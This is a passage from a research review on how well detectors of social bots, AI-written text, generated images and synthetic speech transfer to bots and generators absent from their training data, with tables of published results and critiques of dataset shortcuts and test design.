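They described each account by 30 features of its profile and tweets, and left out network data because Twitter limited how fast outsiders could collect it. In a closed-set test with about 105,000 bots and as many humans, boosted decision trees classified 97.8% of the accounts correctly. They missed 3.2% of the bots and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the humans. With only 500 bots from each of 14 classes, accuracy was 93.9%.

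The leave-one-botnet-out test is leave-one-generator-out testing with each bot class treated as a generator. The test accounts are all bots, so accuracy is the catch rate. Echeverría and colleagues repeated the test 100 times per class on the balanced data and reported results for 13 classes. The Bursty bots were the easiest to catch, at 98.1%. The hardest were "Social spambots #2", at 0.7%. Hays and colleagues describe these spambots as accounts promoting an app called Talnts. Yet a detector trained on only these spambots and humans had an accuracy of 99.5%, so a detector could distinguish them from humans after training on them.

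Even the average of 57.5% is probably too high, because two of the 13 held-out classes seem to overlap. Holding out one would leave many of its accounts in the training data under the other's name. The class "Fake followers" has 721 accounts, exactly the total of three other fake-follower classes in the list (624, 64 and 33), and Hays and colleagues count the same purchased accounts as part of both source datasets. Without the two overlapping classes, the average is 52%.

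The researchers also measured how quickly detection recovered when they moved a few bots from the held-out class into the training data. These catch rates come from a single draw of the data, so the first column differs slightly from the averages above.

| Held-out class | No samples | 4 samples | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 97.4% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| DeBot accounts | 86.7% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
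| Honeypot bots | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 89.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Traditional spambots #4 | 4.0% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| Traditional spambots #1 | 1.7% | 4.3% | 25.7% | 81.6% |
| Social spambots #2 | 0.8% | 21.3% | 86.8% | 98.3% |

Sixteen examples raised the catch rate for Social spambots #2 from under 1% to 87%. The 30 features must already have contained the information needed to recognise these bots, but the detector lacked examples of them. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a good joint classifier existed, but training on the original data did not produce it. By contrast, the catch rate for the honeypot bots, which researchers lured with inactive fake accounts, rose only from 80% to 84% after 256 examples, and these bots overlapped with humans in a plot of the feature space.

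How hard a class of bots is to detect depends on what else the detector has learned. Botometer, a public bot detector, scored 99.4% of the Social spambots #2 above 0.5 but only 2.8% of the Bursty bots, which is almost the reverse of the held-out results.

Transfer could also fail in one direction between similar campaigns. Two of the spambot classes advertised jobs. In an earlier test on the larger dataset, the detector caught about 93% of the smaller class when the researchers held it out, but only about 2% of the larger one. (The column headings in that table appear to have slipped by one place, and these figures assume the reading that matches the second test.)

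### A matrix of datasets

A year later, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, trained a random forest on each of 11 Twitter datasets, using 20 features from the account's profile, and measured its AUC on all the others. Some detectors did very well on another dataset, but none did well on all the others.

The AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, which means that the detector tended to give humans higher bot scores than bots. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the two datasets' labels contradict each other, though they said more features might resolve the contradiction. Correct labels can also produce an AUC below 0.5. In the earlier two-feature example, generator A's detector would have an AUC of 0.02 against bots that average −3 on the first feature, even though every label is correct.

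The matrix may exaggerate how much AUC falls when a forest is tested on a different dataset. The researchers report a perfect AUC for every forest on its own dataset, but when they used five-fold cross-validation, which always tests on accounts left out of training, two of the datasets gave only 0.84 and 0.87. The perfect scores therefore probably come from testing on the training accounts, and closed-set scores on left-out accounts would be lower for at least some datasets.

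Yang and colleagues then gave each dataset two scores. Separability, the average of the dataset's column, measures how easily detectors trained on other datasets tell its bots from its humans. Generalizability, the average of its row, measures how well a detector trained on it does on other datasets. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.18, with a p-value of 0.6, which means that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 60% of the time.

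The correlation between the row and column averages measures how lopsided transfer was. If every pair of datasets transferred equally well in both directions, each row average would equal the matching column average, and the correlation would be 1. A developer can't pick good training data by looking for bots that existing detectors catch easily. A high score on one new dataset also isn't strong evidence of a general detector, because the dataset may be easy. For example, most of the forests did well on a dataset that paired self-declared bots with verified accounts, but poorly on one made of Italian retweeters.

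With 11 datasets, though, the test could detect only a strong relationship. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.7. It gives no evidence that separability predicts generalizability but doesn't rule out a moderate link.

Combining datasets did not remove the problem. A forest trained on all eight candidate training sets had AUCs of 0.91, 0.83, 0.64 and 0.57 on four other datasets. Training on only the best five sets raised these to 0.99, 0.99, 0.68 and 0.60. The researchers chose those five partly by their scores on the same four datasets, so the gain is somewhat overstated.

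### Are the bots different, or only the datasets?

The swipe and typing experiments changed the bots but kept the same human dataset. In Yang and colleagues' matrix, a new dataset usually also had different humans, labelling methods and collection dates. A detector may therefore fail on a new dataset because it learned how one research group found its accounts, regardless of which software ran the bots.

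Hays and colleagues found good evidence of such learning in 2023. They trained decision trees that classified each account using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, and on most benchmarks these came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy. On Cresci-2017, a widely used benchmark, a single question gave 98% accuracy. In one version, the question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters, which had collected people who used that word. On TwiBot-20, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best detector. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

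A rule like the earthquake one describes only the humans in a dataset, so on other data it would flag nearly everyone who had never mentioned an earthquake. If this kind of sampling is why detectors do worse on other datasets, some of the extra errors should be false alarms.

The published results make it possible to check. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one dataset, using only counts of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships, and tested them on the dataset left out. They report both balanced accuracy, which is the average of 1 − F and C, and ordinary accuracy. If a share h of the accounts are human and a share b are bots, then

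accuracy = h(1 − F) + bC

The approximate rates below come from solving for the catch rate C and the false alarm rate F with the published class sizes. The researchers also report F1 scores, which help narrow the rates down.

| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 0.84 | 82% | 14% |
| Midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 77% | 23% |
| Yang-2013 | 0.62 | 99% | 75% |
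| Caverlee-2011 | 0.57 | 52% | 39% |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.55 | 33% | 23% |
| Gilani-2017 | 0.52 | 14% | 9% |

New bots can't change a detector's false alarm rate if the humans stay the same, so the range from 9% to 75% must come largely from differences in the human accounts. This is clearest in Yang-2013, where the detector caught almost all the bots but scored low because it flagged three quarters of the "humans". Those accounts were labelled human because they had not tweeted a known malicious link, which is weak evidence that a person ran them. Gilani-2017 looks more like the failures with swipes, since the detector labelled most accounts as human. But four undergraduates labelled those accounts by judgement, so the misses could reflect unusual bots, disputed labels or both.

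The good results need the same care. Cresci-2017 shares its fake followers with another benchmark, Cresci-2015, which stayed in the training data.

Hays and colleagues also compared datasets that supposedly contain the same type of bot. A shallow decision tree could identify which of seven spambot datasets an account came from with 97% accuracy, or 75% if every dataset counts equally. They attribute this to narrow sampling, but some of the differences they list come from the campaigns. One group of spambots tweeted in Italian because it promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, and most of the accounts in another group liked several tweets while other spammers did not. When a dataset contains a single campaign, a difference between datasets is also a difference between botnets, and this test can't separate the two.

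The leave-one-botnet-out test avoids much of this problem because all its human accounts came from one pool, so different human labels can't explain why the detector missed 99% of the Social spambots #2 accounts. Differences in labelling and collection explain part of the drops in performance between datasets, but not the worst failures on held-out botnets.

The way the researchers collected human accounts may explain one of the successes. They found these accounts by following links from a starting user, so every human except that user had at least one follower, while the Bursty bots had none. A detector could have caught the Bursty bots by their lack of followers, and it might then flag real people who have just opened an account.

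### Learning from accounts without labels

If labels and collection quirks mislead detectors, one response is to learn most of the representation without labels. *BotSSCL* (Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2024) does this with contrastive learning. It makes an altered copy of each account by replacing some of its features with values from other accounts. A neural network then learns to place each account close to its copy and further from other accounts. Only the simple classifier added at the end uses the human and bot labels.

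Akhtar and colleagues trained on one of two datasets, Varol and Gilani, and tested on the other. Both contain bots that closely resemble people. The comparison was BotHunter, an older random forest.

| Detector | Tested on | F1, trained on the same dataset | F1, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotSSCL | Varol | 77% | 68% |
| BotSSCL | Gilani | 79% | 67% |
| BotHunter | Varol | 61% | 51% |
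| BotHunter | Gilani | 70% | 47% |

The F1 scores appear to be averages over humans and bots. If so, random guessing would score nearly 50%, which means BotHunter did no better than chance on the other dataset, while BotSSCL could still separate bots from humans moderately well. Contrastive learning may not be the only reason for BotSSCL's advantage, because it also used the accounts' tweets, whereas BotHunter used only profile data. Akhtar and colleagues call this a leave-one-botnet-out test, but it leaves out a dataset rather than a botnet. The test used only two datasets, so it is hard to know how widely the result holds.

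### Accounts run by language models

All the scores above are dated, since they describe Twitter accounts from before language models could cheaply write a bot's posts. An early comparison in *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) suggested that the change might matter little, because two existing detection methods with F1 scores of 0.757 and 0.855 on traditional bots lost only 0.049 and 0.028 on bots driven by a language model. But if the methods were first trained on the new bots, those losses reflect how hard such bots are to detect rather than how well older detectors transfer.

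Qiao, Tang and colleagues ran a clearer transfer test in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026). They trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on two others, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. Fox8-23 comes from *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) and contains malicious Twitter accounts driven by a language model. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for humans and bots.

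| Detector | Input | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile | 60.4% | 23.4% |
| SVM | Profile | 57.0% | 30.9% |
| Simple neural network | Profile | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa | Posts | 48.9% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned language model | Profile and summary of posts | 73.0% | 70.4% |

The random forest and the SVM did worse than random guessing on Fox8-23. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that received only the posts, was the weakest of the five on TwiBot-20 but the strongest on Fox8-23. The simple neural network and the fine-tuned model had unstable scores on Fox8-23, with standard deviations of 22 and 17 points across five training runs. Qiao and colleagues' own method, which adds training meant to make the detector ignore which dataset an account came from, reached 94.1%.

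The detectors that failed worst did not use the posts at all, and the one that relied entirely on them did best of the five. This suggests that fluent AI-written posts were not what fooled the older detectors. The accounts must have differed from older bots in some other way, such as their follower counts or age. The profile detectors may have failed because the botnet was new, regardless of whether AI wrote its posts.

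The detectors may also have trained on some of the human accounts in the test. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four older datasets, and three of those are in Qiao and colleagues' training list. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, this overlap would somewhat inflate the high scores and make the low ones harder to excuse.

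Detectors do far better when they can train on the new bots. Wang and colleagues' detector, which combines profile, posting and text features, had a closed-set accuracy of 98.5% on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated accounts. The Fox8-23 result has a weakness of the kind Hays and colleagues describe. The humans in Fox8-23 come from datasets several years older than the botnet, and the detector's inputs include the date each account was opened, so it could have learned to separate bots from humans partly by that date.

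Some researchers propose using features that a language model can't rewrite. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained random forests on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. In cross-validation, models using account history and profile data had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for models using text. Katyal then altered the test bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags and punctuation resembled those in human tweets. The text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account-history detector's barely changed.

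That stability follows from the design, because the alterations changed only the text. The experiment included no accounts run by a language model, and in Qiao and colleagues' test the profile-based detectors transferred worst. Katyal's data may also contain a shortcut like the one in TwiBot-20, since Twitter had verified 46% of the humans and only 1% of the bots. Network features may not be reliable either. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that both text-based and network-based detectors did substantially worse on a simulated botnet with human-like connections between its accounts.

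Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether an account is a bot. Such a detector needs no labelled bots, so it can't overfit to a training botnet, but it has performed poorly so far. In Qiao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-nano had a macro-F1 of 39.4% on Fox8-23 and 47.1% on TwiBot-20. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on TwiBot-20, with either no examples or four in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 57%, about what a detector could get by calling every account a bot.

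## What do larger experiments on AI-generated text, images and speech show?

Detectors of AI-generated text, images and speech usually transfer well between closely related generators but much less reliably to new families. In text, a new source of human writing can hurt detection more than a new generator, often by causing false alarms. These studies use the same open-set test as the behavioural studies, but with far more material. The swipe and typing experiments each used two generators, and the largest typing study used twelve. One text study combined seven language models with six ways of prompting them, and one image study used thousands of generators.

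### From ChatGPT to five other language models

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on HC3, a public dataset of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT. They further trained five pretrained language models, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each on about 37,000 answers, half of them human. ChatGPT tends to write longer answers, so they paired human and AI answers of similar length to keep the detectors from relying on word count.

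They then tested the detectors on answers from five models that were not in the training data: TinyLlama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 2. On HC3's questions, RoBERTa's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for these models, compared with 0.999 for ChatGPT. Few open-set results for mouse, touch or web detectors are nearly this high.

When the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, DeBERTa's AUC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to chance. The other detectors mostly still scored well. ELECTRA's AUC, for example, stayed between 0.910 and 0.968. Between the familiar questions and the new ones, BERT's AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.952 for TinyLlama and rose from 0.969 to 0.973 for Llama 2. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of domain is the main obstacle to transfer, but in their data the effect of changing domain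 depends heavily on the detector.

### Why new questions caused false alarms

Another of their tests shows which errors the detectors made. It used human answers from ELI5 and AI answers from Mistral, so the questions, the people and the language model all changed at once. The table compares it with the closed-set test on HC3. The last three columns are approximate because the catch rate is taken to be the average score of the AI texts, which works because most scores were close to 0 or 1. The false alarm rate was then calculated from the catch rate and the accuracy.

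| Detector | AUC, HC3 | AUC, ELI5 | AI texts caught, ELI5 | Human texts flagged, HC3 | Human texts flagged, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 91% | 19% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 100% | 6% | 41% |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 97% | 27% | 27% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 89% | 10% | 12% |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 100% | 22% | 85% |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa caught practically all the answers from Mistral, the new generator, but misclassified many of the new human answers. Although RoBERTa still ranked the texts well, with an AUC of 0.974, at its usual threshold it would have labeled about four in ten human answers as AI-generated.

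The swipe and typing detectors failed in the opposite way, missing new bots while the human data stayed the same. Text detectors can also miss AI text, however. Baidya and colleagues also trained XGBoost on more than 60 style features, such as punctuation and the frequency of stock phrases. Its closed-set AUC was 0.9996, but on ELI5 it missed roughly half of Mistral's answers, while flagging only about 7% of the human ones.

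About 69% of HC3's question pairs also came from Reddit's ELI5 forum, so the two datasets overlap in topic and style. That makes it harder to attribute DeBERTa's collapse to subject matter. The difference may lie partly in how the datasets' creators selected and formatted the text. A technical fault may also have contributed, because DeBERTa's scores on ChatGPT's answers to HC3 questions varied within the same study. Its AUC was 0.991 on the full test set but 0.885 on a sample of 200 AI and 200 human texts, a gap too large to plausibly be chance.

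### Changing the prompt, the model or the dataset

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* introduces a collection of texts that lets researchers change one thing at a time, because a test that changes several at once can't show which of them caused the errors. The collection contains 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models each wrote a counterpart to every human text under each of six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 AI texts.

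The simplest prompt gave only basic information, such as a title and a length. Other prompts had the model reason step by step, copy the style of a human example, or criticise and revise its own draft. The "3-shot" prompt included three human texts from the same source. The researchers removed obvious giveaways from the output, including formatting symbols and opening phrases like "Certainly!"

They trained a separate detector for every combination of prompt, model and source, which made 168 detectors for each of two pretrained networks. Each detector then faced three kinds of test:

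- The prompt changed, but the language model and the source stayed the same.
- The language model changed, but the source and the prompt stayed the same.
- The source changed, but the language model and the prompt stayed the same.

Closed-set accuracy was close to perfect. Only the 3-shot prompt made much difference, with accuracy falling to 80–89% when detectors trained on its texts were tested on those from other prompts, or the reverse. The human texts did not change in this test, so the false alarm rate should have stayed near zero, which would mean the detectors caught only about 60–78% of the AI texts. The language model was the same throughout, so for an open-set test, a generator is a model together with its instructions. Similarly, a web agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness.

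Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Detectors transferred more consistently among the other models.

The largest drop came from a change of source. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news articles, even though the same language model wrote the AI texts in both. Detectors trained on reviews or on answers to questions did better on news. A change of source can therefore lower accuracy more than a change of model, but the size of the drop depends on the two sources. The 57% can't be converted into a catch rate because the human texts changed too, so the errors could be missed AI texts, false alarms or both.

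The researchers suggest that abstracts make poor training data because they contain so many passive verbs, but their own checks give this little support. After they corrected for having tested 80 features, no single feature correlated significantly with accuracy across sources, whereas at least 15 still correlated significantly with accuracy across language models. New sources probably differ in many small ways at once, so adjusting one or two features would be less likely to fix the problem.

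### Which language models resemble each other?

The names of language models don't reliably predict which ones a detector will confuse. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) tested how well detectors transfer among seven OpenAI models on essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Each model wrote 200 essays on each of two public GRE questions. The human data was 200 essays, half for training and half for testing.

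Hao's detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Hao used GPT-2, an older model, to measure the perplexity of every essay and of each sentence in it. Hao then trained one detector for each text-generating model and calculated the AUC for every pairing of training and test model.

The detectors fell into two groups. Those for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini had AUCs above 0.8 on essays from the other models in the group, and many were above 0.9. Detectors for GPT-5 and o4-mini, the successor to o3-mini, also worked well on essays from each other's models, but detectors from either group did poorly on essays from the other group.

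These differences must come from the AI essays, because every test used the same 100 human essays and the same two questions. For the same reason, the matrix can't show how the detectors would do on other questions or other writers. A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognised each model's essays very well, which led Hao to recommend training on every available model. But this was a closed-set test, so it doesn't show how the combined detector would handle an eighth model.

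Baidya and colleagues built a similar matrix from their five open models, using a simpler detector. A pretrained network turned each text into 384 numbers, which an SVM used to separate human from AI texts. Detectors transferred easily between the two Qwen models, and an SVM trained on the larger one had an AUC of 0.941 on the smaller. But an SVM trained on Llama 2 reached only 0.818 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.992 on Llama 2 itself. Versions of a model that share a name may be trained very differently.

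Baidya and colleagues tested whether transfer to a new model can be predicted without labelled data, using three measures of how far the model's texts lie from the ChatGPT texts used in training. They expected detectors to lose more performance on more distant models, but all the correlations between distance and performance loss were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44. The two Qwen models caused the largest drops even though their texts were close to ChatGPT's on these measures.

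The evidence for a reversed relationship is weak, since the study compared only five models and reused their distances for every detector. Still, we have no reason to expect distance alone to predict transfer. In the earlier two-feature example, generator A's detector caught practically all the bots from a cruder, more distant generator. A detector misses a new generator's bots when they fall on the human side of its boundary, and the distance between the two generators doesn't show which side they fall on.

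### Newer models and the human side of the boundary

*Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that represents a text as a network of sentences and measures how similar the sentences are to each other. In four public datasets, the similarity between neighbouring sentences varied more in AI texts than in human ones, which the researchers attribute to habits such as restating the topic at the start of a paragraph. One model may have been an exception, producing text that resembled human writing on this measure.

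The detector's closed-set accuracy was 97.1%. Park and Kim then tested it on texts from three newer models, always against the same 500 human documents.

| Unseen model | Accuracy | AI texts missed | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 20.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 61.6% | 0.7% |

Accuracy fell only to 89%, but the share of texts the detector missed rose from about 4% in the closed-set test to 20%. It missed more than half of the GPT-5 texts.

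Park and Kim found that sentence similarity varies less in GPT-5's texts than in human ones, while in Gemini's it varies about twice as much as in human writing. If a detector has learned to treat high variation as a sign of AI, it will score GPT-5's texts as less likely to be AI than human ones, and lowering the threshold would flag human texts before GPT-5's. They report that adding GPT-5's texts to the training data improved detection but didn't fully solve the problem.

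This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Removing the feature that measures these jumps in similarity lowered the detector's closed-set accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the detector can't depend on it much. CoCo, an older detector that does not use the feature, also did poorly on GPT-5, missing 44% of its texts, compared with 10% of Claude's and 3% of Gemini's. GPT-5's texts may contain fewer of the patterns that both detectors learned from earlier models.

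SeqXGPT, one of several other detectors in the study, came second in the closed-set test with 93.0% accuracy but scored only 57–61% on the three new models. This drop fits the general pattern, but the comparison is flawed. A fixed detector should flag the same human documents every time, yet SeqXGPT's false alarm rate ranged from 32.5% to 42.7% across the three tests, so either its threshold or the human documents must have changed.

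Detectors trained on different datasets can also fail on different new models. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) used 30 linguistic features to train detectors on two datasets from public competitions, PAN and COLING. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING is broader and includes Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific papers. They tested the best detector from each dataset on text from three models released after both datasets were complete. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector missed.

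| Unseen model | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The test contained no human texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The random forest seems to have flagged nearly everything. In an error analysis on 10,000 COLING texts, what appears to be the same detector flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a false alarm rate of 74%. Its low miss rates on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are therefore weak evidence of transfer. The SVM had a false alarm rate of 6% on PAN, so its sharp rise in misses on GPT-5.2 is easier to interpret.

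The random forest relied most on the number of paragraphs. The AI texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it labelled correctly had a median of 17. Paragraph count reflects how someone formatted the dataset more than who wrote the text, so it is a shortcut feature, like the perfectly straight swipes.

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested detectors trained on one dataset against the other. Those trained on PAN had F1 scores of 95–97% on PAN and 67–77% on COLING. Those trained on COLING scored 78–83% on PAN, about as well as on COLING itself, and the researchers suggest that more varied training data may have made them more robust. But a detector that flagged every text would have had an F1 score of 78% on PAN, where about 64% of the test texts were AI-written, and 77% on the 10,000 COLING texts. Several of the trained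 detectors did no better than that, and the apparent success of those trained on COLING may come largely from a tendency to flag everything.

Text from newer models may also be harder to detect for reasons unrelated to transfer. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models whether texts were human or machine-made, without training any of them for the task. The models released in 2026 missed 13.4% of the texts by 2026 models, including their own, but only 6–7% of those by older models. None of these detectors had overfitted to a training generator, so some of the drop in detection that other studies find on new models may occur because those models imitate people better. That would make detection harder even with perfect training data.

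### Images: one GAN, then thousands of generators

In *CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (2020), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a standard neural network on real photographs and images from a single GAN, ProGAN. When they prepared the training images carefully, the network could also distinguish real images from those of most of the ten other generators they tried. This suggested that the image generators of the time shared a flaw.

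Three years later, in the tests by Ojha and colleagues described earlier, a detector of the same kind caught only some of the images from other GANs and almost none from diffusion models. The GAN results may look worse than those from 2020 partly because Wang, Wang and colleagues used average precision. Like the AUC, average precision depends on how a detector ranks images and not on a fixed threshold.

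One response is to train on many more generators. Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators for *Community Forensics*. Most of the generators were text-to-image diffusion models that people had shared online, and the rest included dozens of popular open and commercial systems. Detection improved as the training data covered more generators, even when the added generators had similar designs, and more varied designs also helped.

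The benefit from similar generators is a little surprising, because in the typing experiments three synthesizers that differed only in their random-number algorithm were effectively one. Shared image models probably differ more than that, since their creators train them on different pictures and use different settings. Still, a collection of thousands of related diffusion models contains far fewer independent designs, and it offers less assurance about a future generator that works in a new way.

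Adding sources did not always help with the Twitter datasets, where each new source could also bring labelling errors. By contrast, someone who adds an image generator knows that its images are artificial.

### Speech: attacks reserved for the evaluation

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors of synthetic speech and of recordings altered to sound like another person. The organisers call each method of producing such speech an "attack". They make the test open-set by reserving some attacks for the evaluation set, so that participants can't train on them.

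In the 2019 challenge on synthetic and converted speech, six attacks supplied both the training data and the development data, which participants use to compare versions of a detector and choose settings. The evaluation used 13 attacks, only two of which relied on the same methods as the training data. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, used eight attacks for training, eight others for development and 16 for evaluation. Because the development attacks are also absent from the training data, participants can select the version that transfers best without using the evaluation set. Some evaluation attacks are modified versions of earlier ones, such as by adding a filter designed to mislead detectors, so they are not all equally new.

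Error rates differed widely between the two challenges. AASIST, a neural network often used as a baseline, has an equal error rate of 0.83% on the 2019 evaluation data, but 29.1% in ASVspoof 5 after training on the new challenge's data. Both evaluations consisted mainly of unseen attacks, so the label "unseen" is a poor guide to how hard an attack is to detect. The newer speech was also harder because the genuine recordings came from many more speakers in varied conditions, and some of the audio had been compressed.

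Among ASVspoof 5 entries allowed to use outside data, the best had an equal error rate of 2.6%. These entries could build on large networks pretrained on other speech, and such networks may already represent much of the natural variation between voices.

### What does not carry over to behavioural data

The high scores for text don't imply that a swipe or mouse detector could transfer equally well. A long answer gives a detector hundreds of words to examine and an image gives it millions of pixels, while each swipe in the 2020 experiment supplied six touch features. Text detectors are much less reliable on short texts. In two of its three tests, Park and Kim's detector flagged 64% to 71% of human texts shorter than 500 characters as AI-generated, compared with under 1% of longer ones.

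The best text and speech detectors also start from networks pretrained on enormous amounts of human writing or speech. Most of the touch, mouse and typing detectors described earlier had no comparable pretraining and learned from a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

Bots can also differ from one another more fundamentally than text or image generators do. Most language models learn to predict human text with broadly similar networks, and most image models of a given period share a basic design, which gives their output common flaws. Among bots, one program moves the mouse in straight lines, another replays a recording of a real person, and an AI agent may not move the mouse at all. There is no reason to expect a detector to find the same flaw in all three. The clusters among OpenAI's models therefore give little indication of how many families of bot exist or how much those families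 differ.

False alarm rates are just as hard to carry over to new data. Park and Kim's detector flagged 1.6% of human texts in its closed-set test but 25% of a sample of BBC news articles, apparently because professional news writing follows a regular structure. A behavioural detector could similarly raise more false alarms with new devices, tasks or groups of users, but results from news articles can't be used to estimate how many more.

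Most of the text in these studies also came from models that nobody had told to avoid detection. When Baidya and colleagues had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT's answers twice to sound more human, the share that DistilBERT caught fell from 99.5% to 67.5%, though RoBERTa still caught 91%. Bot operators have a stronger incentive to evade detection, and they can often see whether a website has blocked them and try again.

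## Which training methods help against unseen generators?

Several methods help, but none works reliably across the studies. Adding a second kind of signal and training on a wider range of generators have the best evidence, though the evidence for the latter comes mainly from AI-generated text, not behavioural data. Detectors trained only on human data don't depend on any one generator, but they miss many good imitations. Some of the highest scores come from closed-set tests, which can't show whether a method helps detect bots from unseen generators.

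### Training on human data alone

A one-class detector never trains on bots, so any test of it is an open-set test. The touch, mouse and typing studies each tried a one-class SVM.

| Data | Test bots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swipes, touch | Handcrafted | 62.3% |
| Swipes, touch | GAN | 54.6% |
| Swipes, touch + accelerometer | Handcrafted | 89.2% |
| Swipes, touch + accelerometer | GAN | 79.4% |
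| Mouse, 6 simple features | Ten kinds | 66.3% |
| Mouse, 37 muscle-based features | Ten kinds | 64.4% |
| Mouse, both sets of features | Ten kinds | 59.9% |
| Typing, 500 typists | Each of three synthesizers | 53% |

Most of these scores are poor, but a detector trained on one kind of bot can do even worse on another. With accelerometer data, the one-class SVM of Acien and colleagues beat all three of their two-class detectors on unfamiliar swipes. It scored 89.2% on handcrafted swipes, compared with 82.4% to 86.0% for the two-class detectors, and 79.4% on GAN swipes, compared with 54.4% to 68.8%. (This assumes, as before, that the open-set columns name the test generator.) The result was the opposite for typing, where the one-class SVM of DeAlcala and colleagues stayed near 53%, while their LSTM reached 99% on a synthesizer it had not trained on.

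The earlier two-feature example can explain both results. Suppose a one-class detector flags samples that lie far from the human average, with a threshold that flags 5% of humans. It catches 77% of the bots from both generator A and generator B. A two-class detector trained on A, with the same false alarm rate, catches 91% of A's bots but only 5% of B's. The one-class detector is less sensitive to A's flaw because it also checks for flaws in every other direction.

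This loss grows with the number of features. With 35 more features on which A's bots don't differ from humans, people differ from the average in 37 ways, so A's single flaw adds little to the overall distance, and the one-class detector catches only 26% of A's bots. The two-class detector still catches 91%, because it can learn to ignore the added features. The mouse study shows the same pattern. When Acien and colleagues added the six simple features to the 37 muscle-based ones, the two-class SVM's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 98.2%, but the one-class SVM's fell from 64.4% to 59.9%.

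Some imitations also lie well within the range of human behaviour. With only 20 typists in the training data, the one-class typing detector's accuracy was as low as 43%. On a balanced test, that means its false alarm rate was 14 percentage points higher than its catch rate. A synthesizer that pools everyone's timings types at roughly average speed, which may look more typical than a real person who is unusually fast or slow. That can't be the whole reason, because bots that copied one person's speed got the same score. But a one-class detector can't learn that overly average typing is suspicious, because it rates average typing as the most human.

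With 500 typists in the training data, the two-class SVM, random forest and LSTM that DeAlcala and colleagues tested separated synthetic typing from human typing with 90–100% accuracy. The researchers take the low one-class accuracy as a sign that their synthetic typing is realistic, but it shows only that a weak detector could not reliably tell the two apart.

The method needs no bot data, but it depends heavily on the human data. If that data doesn't include people who use a certain phone, have a certain disability or work in a certain way, the detector may flag them as bots.

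### Using a GAN's discriminator as the detector

A GAN's discriminator is already a detector, since it is trained to separate human samples from artificial ones. Acien and colleagues trained four GANs on mouse movements, each with a discriminator of a different size. They tested the discriminators on GAN movements and on function-based ones, which none of them had trained on.

| Units in the discriminator's two layers | GAN movements | Function-based movements |
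|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| 64 and 32 | 99.9% | 74.0% |
| 32 and 16 | 99.7% | 81.4% |
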